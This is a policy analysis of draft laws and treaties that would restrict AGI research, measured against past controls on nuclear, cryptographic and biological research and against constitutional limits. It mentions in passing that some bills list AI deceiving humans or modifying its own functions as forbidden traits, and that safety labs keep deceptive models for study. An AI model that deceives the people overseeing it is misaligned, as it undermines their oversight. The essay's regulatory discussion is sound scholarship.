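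The paragraph also binds only governments. Each state would have to pass its own criminal law covering individuals, and that law would have to specify details that a treaty can omit, including what the accused must have known.

### Leaving the definition to a committee

The Research Controls division may interpret and clarify the categories, and may change the definition of restricted research and the line between the tiers. It can do so when conditions change or when a researcher, an organisation or a member state asks. Changes must follow the treaty's general procedure for amending technical rules.

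Benson-Tilsen, who proposed the offences based on intent, summarised the article as setting up a committee to decide what counts as AGI research and banning whatever the committee chooses. He supports a ban but worries that the committee would be too lenient, because companies and governments would constantly press it for looser rules. If it gave in, it could easily pretend it had drawn a good boundary. One of the drafters conceded that the team had no good answers yet about the article's details and might work on them next.

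This reply is candid, but it does not answer the criticism. Some delegation is unavoidable, because a legislature could not have listed Muon in 2023. But the division can also change the definition itself, so the general test in the first paragraph limits the division only until the division rewrites it. A safer clause would let officials decide which methods meet a fixed test, and let only the governments or legislatures that adopted the test change it.

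The later draft contains the start of another answer. For the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. A whitelist is far easier to write than a list of forbidden methods, because the permitted methods already exist. It suits large runs, which need approval anyway, but it would be intolerable as a rule for all research, because nobody could try anything new without asking permission.

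### Plans that mostly leave human researchers alone

An earlier draft treaty, built around a global compute cap, shows how easily a ban can leave out research. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in algorithms, architectures or techniques that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or improves what AI can do. This definition is thorough because it includes savings in data and money, which neither version of Article VIII names, and does not require an advance to be "significant" or "dramatic".

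But the treaty's operative articles never use the term. They prohibit AGI, other dangerous systems and any training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and they require states to meet at least once a year to review the thresholds. According to the text, better algorithms will make dangerous AI cheaper to develop, so it would keep lowering the cap. The weather researcher, the AI company with a new pretraining recipe and everyone else could continue as long as their experiments stayed under the cap.

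*A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI published in 2024, includes a prohibition on AI systems that improve other AI systems. The prohibition depends on who does the research, so a person may look for a better optimizer, but an AI system may not design its own successors. This approach has become more attractive as AI has taken over more of the work at leading companies, and it allows most university research. It does little to limit the improvements that people find without AI, which until recently made up nearly all improvements.

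The campaign group PauseAI wants to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can guarantee their safety, with an exemption for narrow AI. In the longer term, it suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms. Delaying those limits makes sense if a compute cap works for the first few years, but discoveries published in that time would remain public.

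The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. A company would presumably have to slow down whether its gains came from chips, data or secret methods, so officials would not need to know the source of the gains. However, such a limit would apply only to organisations that train models, not to a mathematician or a small laboratory whose paper improves everyone else's models.

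### The American bill's list of traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mainly regulates systems. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include both human-level systems and any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also counts if somebody could "easily" modify it to reach human level. This closes a loophole in which a company builds a dangerous model and disables part of it, but "easily" depends on methods that other people may discover after the model is finished.

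The bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of six of what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. These are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to the text quoted by Reason. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reports that others include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

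Del Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. His objection rests on this list, which includes hacking and automated research, because the sponsors attributed both abilities to today's models when they announced the bill. Schlangen also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. People can argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the bill also covers systems that simply "automate" it, which has no threshold.

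The objection seems correct about what the quoted words mean. A supporter could reply that the sponsors intend to stop current development, as the pause shows. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a ban on possessing any model with one of the six traits could cover models that millions of people use at work. The bill needs a measure of how much research a system can automate, or a rule for systems that already exist when it takes effect.

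The word "possess" causes another difficulty, because a safety laboratory that keeps a deceptive model to study why it deceives people possesses a system with a forbidden trait. The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for research, but it says the new agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so officials might authorise such work.

The ban on precursor characteristics applies to systems, so it would not cover a paper describing a new optimizer. The bill would affect such research mostly through AI companies, which would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. Even Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would have almost no existing language to draw on, because the present text uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

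### How the British draft treats research

The British draft comes closer to a research ban and is more carefully worded. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft defines a superintelligent AI system, without referring to its intelligence, as one that can cause serious damage to national security because it can overpower, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

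The main offence in ControlAI's draft is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop such a system or facilitate its development. Facilitating includes any activity designed to materially improve a "precursor skill". The four skills are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies, each with little or no human direction. It is no defence that the activity was meant to produce benefits, or that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

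The last phrase prevents an AI company from evading the ban by working through a weather research group, but it also removes protection from some people who deserve it. For example, a university team that trains an AI agent to break into test networks so that hospitals can fix their weak points is deliberately improving a precursor skill. The team's good purpose would not help it in court, and its members could face up to life in prison.

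The intentional offence does not cover the weather researcher, because she designed her optimizer to predict storms. A second offence covers anyone who acts with reckless disregard for the risk of facilitating superintelligence. The draft presumes a substantial risk if a person's activities are "materially connected with" a material improvement in a precursor skill. If a company trains a language model with her optimizer and the model becomes much better at hacking, prosecutors could argue that her work is materially connected with that improvement. They would still have to show that she failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead despite it, and that a reasonable person with her expertise would not have done so.

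She might also have a defence, but only if she did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that she was contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. As an expert on optimizers, she would struggle to meet the second condition, since everyone in her field knows that a good optimizer usually works on other models too. She would probably be acquitted, but her university's lawyer cannot promise her that beforehand.

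The draft handles research by AI systems separately, under the category of "precursor accelerant", a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The first one it names is automated AI research. An AI system is doing such research if it influences the work's goals, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. This is far more precise than the American bill's "automate". A company could let AI write its code and still comply if people approved each important decision.

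The definition is also too broad because the draft uses "AI system" to mean nearly any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A hospital that let an AI agent choose the design of its X-ray model might therefore count as automating AI research. Limiting the accelerant to research on general-purpose AI would solve this with little downside.

Its treatment of delegated power is the part most worth copying. The home secretary must prescribe precautions for AI developers, such as filtering out training data that teaches hacking, but must first give Parliament a statement explaining which dangers each precaution addresses, how it is supposed to work, and why the precautions restrict no more than necessary. The home secretary must review that statement at least every six months. MIRI's division has no comparable duty to explain itself.

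ControlAI's draft is meant to require Parliament's active approval for adding new accelerants, which would extend the research ban. But because of a numbering mistake, the provision that requires approval refers to itself instead of to the power to add accelerants. Read literally, it leaves that power under the draft's default procedure, in which regulations stand unless Parliament rejects them. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but a law that carries life sentences shouldn't rely on that.

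### Why the EU's exemption would not work here

The EU AI Act takes nearly the opposite position on research. It exempts AI systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

These exclusions make sense in a law about products, where the danger mostly begins when a customer uses the system, but with AGI it may begin in the laboratory. A company could train a superintelligence and use it only for its own research, and an exemption copied from the EU would cover everything until the company lost control. The British draft is right to reject a general research defence, but it goes too far by offering nothing in its place. Research exemptions in an AGI ban have to describe permitted activities, as MIRI's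 later article does for specific applications.

The table compares the texts that define research or development in enough detail.

| Text | Does it restrict research itself? | Main test | Exemption for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article VIII, book version | Yes | Technique and field | None |
| Article VIII, November 2025 | Yes | Effect | Specific applications |
| Compute-cap treaty | No, only training and systems | Scale | None needed |
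| Sanders-Casar bill | Mostly through systems and the pause | Traits of the system | None in the sponsors' summary |
| British draft | Yes, in part | Purpose, recklessness and automation | None |
| EU AI Act | No | Use and type of system | Nearly all research before release |

### A model clause

A drafter could combine the general test in MIRI's later article with the British draft's limits on officials, and restrict research at the stage where someone adapts a method to general-purpose AI. Italics in the clause below mark the choices a legislature would still have to make.

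> **1. Restricted research** means developing a new method for general-purpose AI models, adapting one to them, or testing one on them, if the method would *materially* increase what such models can do or reduce the compute needed to train or run them. Methods include ways of selecting or generating training data. Restricted research also includes work that would *materially* help anyone evade inspections under this law.

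A number, such as a 1.2-fold saving in compute, could replace "materially". This would give researchers more certainty, but the law would then have to count related improvements together. "General-purpose" also needs a definition. The EU's rule of thumb of 10²³ FLOP would be far too high, because researchers usually try new methods on small models first. A better definition would cover any model trained to handle text on a wide range of subjects, whatever its size.

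> **2. Permitted research.** Anyone may do research for a specific application if the experiments fit that application. Anyone may examine, attack or monitor an existing model without making it more capable. *Training methods designed for slow connections between computers need a licence even when they serve a specific application.*

The first sentence borrows the consistency check from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It protects the weather researcher while she tests her optimizer on weather models, but not if she tries it on a language model. The second sentence protects evaluation and most interpretability research, which none of the American, British or MIRI texts clearly does. The third would require the hospitals that train a shared diagnostic model to get a licence. A legislature could instead exempt medical models below a certain size, and accept that someone might learn from them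 how to train larger models in secret.

> **3. Licences.** Restricted research is banned unless the regulator has licensed it. The regulator may license work that serves *safety, enforcement or specific applications*, if the researchers can keep dangerous results from spreading.

This supplies the criterion that both versions of Article VIII lack. Licensed work corresponds to MIRI's controlled tier, so preference training could continue there under supervision. The list of purposes is open to choice because many companies will ask for a fourth, lowering running costs. It seems safer to leave that purpose out at first, because cheaper answers also make it cheaper to attempt hard problems repeatedly.

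> **4. Assistance.** No one may knowingly fund, host, supervise or publish banned research, or supply chips for it. Anyone may teach and discuss *methods that were public before this law took effect*.

A stricter legislature might forbid courses on training large models. That would leave fewer people able to break the law in 20 years, but it would also deprive safety laboratories and the regulator of trained staff. Paragraph 1 already forbids the more dangerous step of adapting an old method to general-purpose AI in a new way.

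> **5. Offences and orders.** Anyone who *knowingly* does banned research commits an offence. The regulator may require researchers to show it *new optimizers and architectures for neural networks* before publication. If a method from permitted research would have an effect described in paragraph 1, the regulator may order the researcher not to publish it, and disobeying the order is an offence. A researcher who promptly reports an accidental discovery is not guilty of an offence for making it.

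The American and British bills both punish recklessness, which makes it harder for a company to avoid guilt by asking no questions. But punishing recklessness would also frighten people like the weather researcher away from legal work. One solution is to punish recklessness only in organisations that have trained very large models, and to require proof of knowledge for everyone else. The rule on accidental discoveries resembles a self-reporting scheme in the British draft, but that scheme would protect only those who had taken prescribed precautions. The protection here is wider because a researcher who fears prosecution may hide a discovery or give it to someone who will use it.

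Prior review is the most intrusive part of the clause. A legislature that dislikes reviewing scientific papers could drop the requirement and rely on researchers to report dangerous methods voluntarily, but most of those arising from permitted research would then probably become public.

> **6. Changes.** The regulator may publish and revise, with reasons, a list of methods that meet the test in paragraph 1, but may not change the test. It may extend the ban to another approach to AI, such as brain emulation, if there is good evidence that the approach could lead to AGI. The extension lapses unless *the legislature approves it within six months*.

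Letting officials act first and get approval afterwards allows them to respond within days if somebody finds a method as important as the Transformer. Requiring approval beforehand would better protect researchers from a regulator that overreaches, but the method could spread during the debate. In a treaty, the executive council could give the approval.

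## Checking the clause against earlier controls on research

Nobody has tried to enforce a clause like this one on AI research, but the US government has restricted research in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. In each field, officials had to define which work was restricted, found that their definition covered harmless work and missed some dangerous work, and later changed it. American courts have ruled on some of these controls, and their rulings would limit what the clause could do.

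### Nuclear research and the "born secret" rule

Nuclear secrecy began voluntarily in 1940, before the United States entered the war, when American physicists set up a committee to review papers on splitting uranium atoms before journals published them. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes one result that was withheld, American measurements showing that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, ruled it out and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist suggests that their weapons work might have gone very differently if they had seen the American figure.

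Congress made this secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress found the two hard to separate, so the final Act covered nearly everything. Its new category, Restricted Data, included "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power.

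Information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, without an official decision and even if it doesn't belong to the government. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home breaks no law by thinking of it, but he can't tell anyone who lacks clearance and might not be allowed to keep his own notes. The model clause similarly restricts research as soon as it meets the test in paragraph 1, whether or not the regulator has listed the method. It goes further by forbidding the research itself, not only sharing it.

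The 1946 definition covered a lot of lawful work. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop uranium centrifuge research that it had previously allowed, and they complied.

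Secrecy also covered civilian fusion research, which aims to produce energy by joining hydrogen nuclei. The Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999), a list of declassified subjects, records that in 1955 the government let the public know only that it was interested in controlled fusion and where the work took place. In 1959, after Soviet, British and American scientists had begun to compare results openly, the government declassified all the controlled fusion research.

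Laser-driven fusion took much longer. A laser can crush a tiny ball of hydrogen fuel until it starts to fuse, which resembles part of how a hydrogen bomb works. A 1964 rule classified research on lasers above 100 gigawatts or 1 kilojoule per pulse, along with any laser use that ignited the fuel.

*Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) shows how secrecy affected one private company. Brueckner, a physicist who had once advised the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, calculated in the late 1960s that a laser would compress the fuel as well as heat it. He took the idea to the company KMS. In 1969 the commission told him that the work was classified and he had to stop. He and KMS appealed to the commissioners, who let the work continue, and KMS hired about 40 scientists. Brueckner remembered the delay as a few months and the commission as fair, but Wellerstein notes that letters from the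 time give a different impression. In 1972 Brueckner was upset when scientists at a government laboratory published ideas that secrecy had kept out of his own papers.

The commission decided what KMS could say while the commission's own laboratories worked on the same problem. An AI regulator should not belong to an organisation that competes with the researchers it restricts. MIRI's Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, might have trouble avoiding this conflict of interest.

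The government declassified laser fusion research in stages until 1998. In 1993 it released most information on fuel capsules that absorb less than 10 megajoules. That limit is 10,000 times the one in the 1964 rule, although the two measure slightly different things. Laser fusion turned out to need about a thousand times more energy than Brueckner first calculated. A compute cap, by contrast, would have to fall over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

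The government was less strict with mathematics. In March 1946 it released methods of applied mathematics and computation, including theories of diffusion and shock waves, as long as authors illustrated them with declassified subjects. By 1948 it had released all pure and applied mathematics that did not reveal other secrets. The model clause draws a similar line. It leaves general methods alone and restricts their adaptation to general-purpose AI. The line worked for bombs because a diffusion equation applied to an ordinary gas does not reveal the size of a bomb's core. It would work less well for the weather researcher, because the optimizer she illustrates with storms is the same one a language model developer needs.

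Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to encourage nuclear power. The 1946 Act had allowed officials to release data only if publication would not adversely affect national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, they must now release whatever they can publish "without undue risk". Under 1998 rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information*, officials had to presume that mathematics, physics, biology and other basic sciences were unclassified unless specific criteria indicated otherwise.

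Under those rules, privately produced information could also be classified as Restricted Data only if the energy secretary or the deputy personally decided so in writing. Quist reports that the first such decision came in June 2001 and concerned a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), members of the public can also ask officials to release information and appeal if they refuse. The model clause lacks a presumption in favour of basic science and a way to appeal, and should include both.

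None of this kept the knowledge in one country. Spies helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without access to secrets, and within three years they had a credible design. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are much harder to obtain than a design.

### Cryptography, where the secret was arithmetic

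Cryptography is the closest precedent for AI because the government tried to control mathematics and code. Much of modern encryption relies on public keys, which let anyone lock a message that only one person can unlock. In RSA, the best-known method, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and recovers the 4 as the remainder. Anyone who can split 33 into its two primes can work out the secret power, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

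From the 1950s the US government classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The law did not forbid research, but foreigners read journals and attend conferences, so publishing could count as exporting. In 1977 a National Security Agency employee warned a professional society that its cryptography meetings might break the law. The next year the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after protests.

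In 1981 a committee of academics and officials proposed voluntary review as a compromise. Authors could send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not demand them. The arrangement depended on everyone's goodwill. In 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

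Even complete secrecy did not keep the main idea behind RSA encryption from spreading for long. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973. Three researchers at MIT found it independently four years later, although GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997.

By the 1990s the boundary had become hard to defend. In 1994 officials decided that a textbook containing encryption programs could leave the country freely, but a floppy disk with the same programs could not. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, took advantage of this by printing its code as a book and scanning the pages in Europe.

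The government also set a numerical limit. Companies could easily get permission to export software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The limit lost its value as hardware got cheaper, much as a fixed compute cap loses its value as methods improve.

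In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls on dual-use goods. New rules in January 2000 let companies export most retail products after one review, and let people post public source code if they notified the government.

The export controls did very little to keep strong encryption from people who wanted it, but companies obeyed them and for years sold weaker versions of their software abroad. This suggests that companies would mostly obey a research ban even if some individuals did not. Their obedience would matter more with AI, because few organisations can train a frontier model, whereas anyone can run an encryption program.

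The export rules also applied only to Americans, so foreign companies could supply what American ones could not. An American research ban would have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### Lists of germs and experiments

The US government has controlled dangerous biology mainly through conditions on research money. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year. The government issued the first of several policies in March 2012.

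| Measure | Agents covered | Experiments covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 named agents and toxins | 7 types |
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any likely to make them more harmful or contagious in mammals |
| 2017 review process | Pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Any that enhance them |
| 2024 policy | Dozens of agents, plus potential pandemic pathogens | 9 types, plus work that creates or enhances pandemic pathogens |
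| 2025 executive order | Any infectious agent or toxin | 7 types, if the consequences for society could be significant |

Under the 2012 policy, a project needed special oversight only if it used one of 15 listed agents and might produce one of seven listed effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective. Scientists could usually tell whether their projects were covered. But the list of agents left out the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, as well as horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. A Canadian team rebuilt horsepox from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, with money from a private company, and published the method in 2018. Critics worried that someone could use the same method to make smallpox.

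The 2014 pause covered gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. It stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten, including efforts to adapt MERS to mice so that researchers could test treatments. The pause ended in December 2017, and the review process that replaced it examined only three or four projects in its first five years.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 replaced a broader policy that was due to take effect the next day. The order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined without a list of agents. The definition covers work that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, so it combines a purpose test with an effect test. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years.

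By July 2025 the National Institutes of Health had identified more than 40 projects that might be covered and asked scientists to suspend them. Some were on tuberculosis. Researchers routinely study tuberculosis drugs by growing bacteria that resist them, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. The order gave officials 120 days to write a detailed policy, and they missed the deadline.

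Replacing named agents with general effects seems to have made the rules harder to evade, but also much harder to follow. Article VIII has made a similar change, from broad categories to a test of significant effects, and could also become hard to follow if officials apply the test before they explain it. The model clause avoids some of this difficulty by requiring both a general-purpose model and a material gain, much as the 2012 policy required both a listed agent and a listed effect.

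Mirror life offers a more hopeful comparison. Most biological molecules come in a left-handed and a right-handed form. Living things make their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise molecules partly by their shape. They thought building one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try.

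The same scientists wanted research on single mirror molecules to continue. The body's enzymes can hardly break these molecules down, which might make them useful as long-lasting drugs. It is harder to decide where to set a limit between a single molecule and a cell. In 2022 Ting Zhu's laboratory in China made a mirror version of an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and used it to produce mirror RNA for parts of a ribosome, the machine that builds proteins. A complete mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. At meetings in 2025, scientists debated whether to stop at the mirror ribosome or only at later steps. Zhu has objected to halting work on mirror molecules because of what others might build.

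The debate over mirror bacteria also involves a dispute over upstream fields, but its final product is easier to define. A bacterium is either a mirror bacterium or not, few laboratories can do the intermediate work, and no industry depends on whole mirror cells. Scientists could therefore agree that nobody should build mirror bacteria while still arguing about the earlier steps. AI has no final step that is as clearly defined, and its intermediate products already earn companies a great deal of money.

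### What AI research lacks

Nuclear secrecy had advantages that controls on AI research mostly lack, the most important being that bomb material was scarce. A person who learned how to build a bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and the factories that make them are large and fairly easy to detect. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but companies have already sold millions of them for ordinary purposes, and no one knows how few a developer would need to build AGI.

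Nuclear secrets were also easier to recognise than important advances in AI. A reviewer could see that a paper gave the critical mass of plutonium or the dimensions of a weapon, but a new optimizer for training AI models looks like hundreds of others until somebody tests it, and even its inventor may not know how important it is. Nuclear research took place mainly in government laboratories whose staff accepted security clearances, while AI researchers work for private companies in many countries, often move between them, and have published much of what they know.

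Chemical weapons rules have some of the advantages of nuclear controls because inspectors can weigh a chemical. Controls on cryptography had none of these advantages and lasted only as long as companies feared prosecution and few people outside government worked on the subject. A ban on AI research would fall between the nuclear and cryptography cases, and closer to the nuclear one if chip tracking worked.

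### What American courts might allow

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers often treat this phrase as the court's test, although it comes from Stewart's separate opinion.

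The born secret rule has been seriously tested in court only once. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. About six months later a newspaper printed much the same information, and the government dropped the case. Quist describes the case as the government's only lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. No appeals court has decided whether the rule is constitutional.

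Many summaries overstate what the encryption cases decided. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code counts as speech, and later that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, called the rules a "prepublication licensing scheme". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the full history.

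That opinion is no longer law. In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Patel dismissed the lawsuit in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing (a sufficient personal stake) to challenge the rules. *the bernstein cryptography case is dismissed* (2003) complains that the government avoided defeat by relaxing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down and by promising not to prosecute.

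Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export the printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a ruling that still stands, that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court did not strike down the export rules. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the revised export rules, and said that judges should also weigh what code can do when a computer runs it.

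In September 2025, MIRI published *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), which analyses how such cases apply to AI. It considers two policies, licensing AI models and classifying AI research. MIRI warns that the subject is outside its team's expertise and presents the analysis as a starting point. Mark, a fellow from another organisation, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, since people write and discuss them, but probably not a model's parameters, which are closer to instructions for a machine.

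Mark expects that classifying AI research would often lead to prior restraints, and that judges would accept them only with hard evidence of danger. In The Progressive's case, the destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known. The danger from superintelligence is still a prediction, and Mark finds no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. Mark describes the Bernstein and Progressive decisions as not binding outside their original jurisdictions. Neither is binding even within them, because the Bernstein opinion was withdrawn and the Progressive decision was a trial judge's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

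Licensing has better prospects, since a licence requirement for speech can survive if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Mark also points to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. The ruling helps the case for a research ban, though it concerned aid to particular organisations, not papers addressed to everybody.

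Paragraph 5 of the model clause would probably fail as written. It lets the regulator demand to see new optimizers before publication and forbid their release, with no deadline, hearing or burden of proof. A better version would let the weather researcher publish after, say, 30 days unless the regulator had shown in court that her method met the test in paragraph 1. Even that might fail, because a judge could require proof of direct and immediate harm, and cutting compute by a third would hardly qualify.

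The rest of the clause is easier to defend legally. Training a model is more conduct than speech, even if the model's design is speech, so the government can probably regulate experiments much more easily than papers. It can also decide what research to fund, as it has in biology. A regulator could make review before publication a condition of a research licence. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's agreement to such a review, but it might not apply the same reasoning to scientists who need a licence to do their work at all.

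A criminal law must also not be so vague that people can't tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule on crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The court had less trouble with asking a jury to judge how risky someone's actual conduct had been. MIRI's phrase "materially advance toward ASI" is uncomfortably close to the rule the court struck down, since nobody knows what would lead to a system that does not exist. The model clause should be less vague, because experts can measure a method's effect on existing models and prosecutors must prove that the researcher knew what she was doing.

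An American regulator would also need explicit authority from Congress, which courts now expect before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. Even with that authority, making new rules can be slow. By Mark's account, each of two White House reviews can last 90 days, and public comment between them can take 30 to 180, for a total of 210 to 360 days if both reviews run to their limit. If the compute needed for a given model falls 3-fold a year, it would fall about 1.9-fold to 3-fold in that time. Congress would therefore have to exempt the regulator from the usual procedure for it to act within days, as paragraph 6 intends.

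### Academic freedom in other countries

Many constitutions outside the United States explicitly protect research. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but permits limits that are set by law, necessary and proportionate. Germany's constitution protects research without mentioning any exception, so a restriction has to protect some other constitutional value, such as life or health. In 2010 its Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms against a challenge based partly on research freedom. Preventing an AI catastrophe would presumably count as protecting life. It would be harder to show that a narrower rule could not provide the same protection.

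EU export controls exempt "basic scientific research", but the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team that altered H5N1, that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in 2012. In 2013 a court sided with the government, reasoning that his work had a practical aim and so was not basic research. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied, so it remains unclear how far it would protect a paper on a new optimizer.

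British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, but they cannot strike it down and must leave Parliament to respond. If Sobel's bill passed, it would remain in force even if judges thought it violated free expression. China's constitution also promises freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts do not overturn national laws on constitutional grounds.

The United States, which has the strongest legal limits on the government's power to suppress publications, would be one of the two leading members of MIRI's treaty. Signing the treaty would not remove those limits, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. American negotiators would need a text that let each state meet its obligations by controlling experiments, funding and licences, even where its courts would not let it stop a paper.

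## Classifying projects, checking compliance and revising the list

A government that controls experiments, funding and licences still has to decide which projects those controls cover. Officials would make thousands of these decisions a year, mostly about unfinished work, and researchers would need a way to contest bad ones.

### One proposal from registration to publication

Suppose the weather researcher wants an optimizer that tunes itself, because her current one needs careful tuning for each model. She plans to test it on storm forecasts, with no training run above 10²¹ FLOP.

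Scher suggests that people and organisations whose ordinary work is close to restricted research should register their plans before they start. He expects this mainly to stop people from breaking the rules by accident. It would also deprive deliberate offenders of an excuse, because anyone caught doing restricted research would either have been approved by mistake or have avoided registering. American universities already review experiments on people in this way. Those reviews are slow, but Scher thinks software could make the process much faster.

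An official then classifies the plan. Under the model clause the researcher needs no licence, because her experiments fit her application. But a self-tuning optimizer would also be useful to language model developers, so a cautious official might classify it as restricted anyway. She could apply for a licence or appeal. People outside the regulator should decide the appeal by a set deadline, because a year's wait would use up half of a two-year research contract.

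If the method works, she has to show it to the regulator before she publishes it. The official who classified her plan had to guess because there was nothing to measure, but the regulator's staff can now test her optimizer on small language models.

Some projects will produce discoveries that nobody expected when they were registered. Article IX of the model treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would have each country set up an agency with a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The agency would pass these reports to the Research Controls division, keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring areas and tell them what the restricted categories are. Advising researchers costs little and could prevent a lot of harm, because a researcher who can get a quick answer by telephone is less likely to abandon legal work. The article has no procedure for appeals.

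### Whether anyone can predict what a project will do

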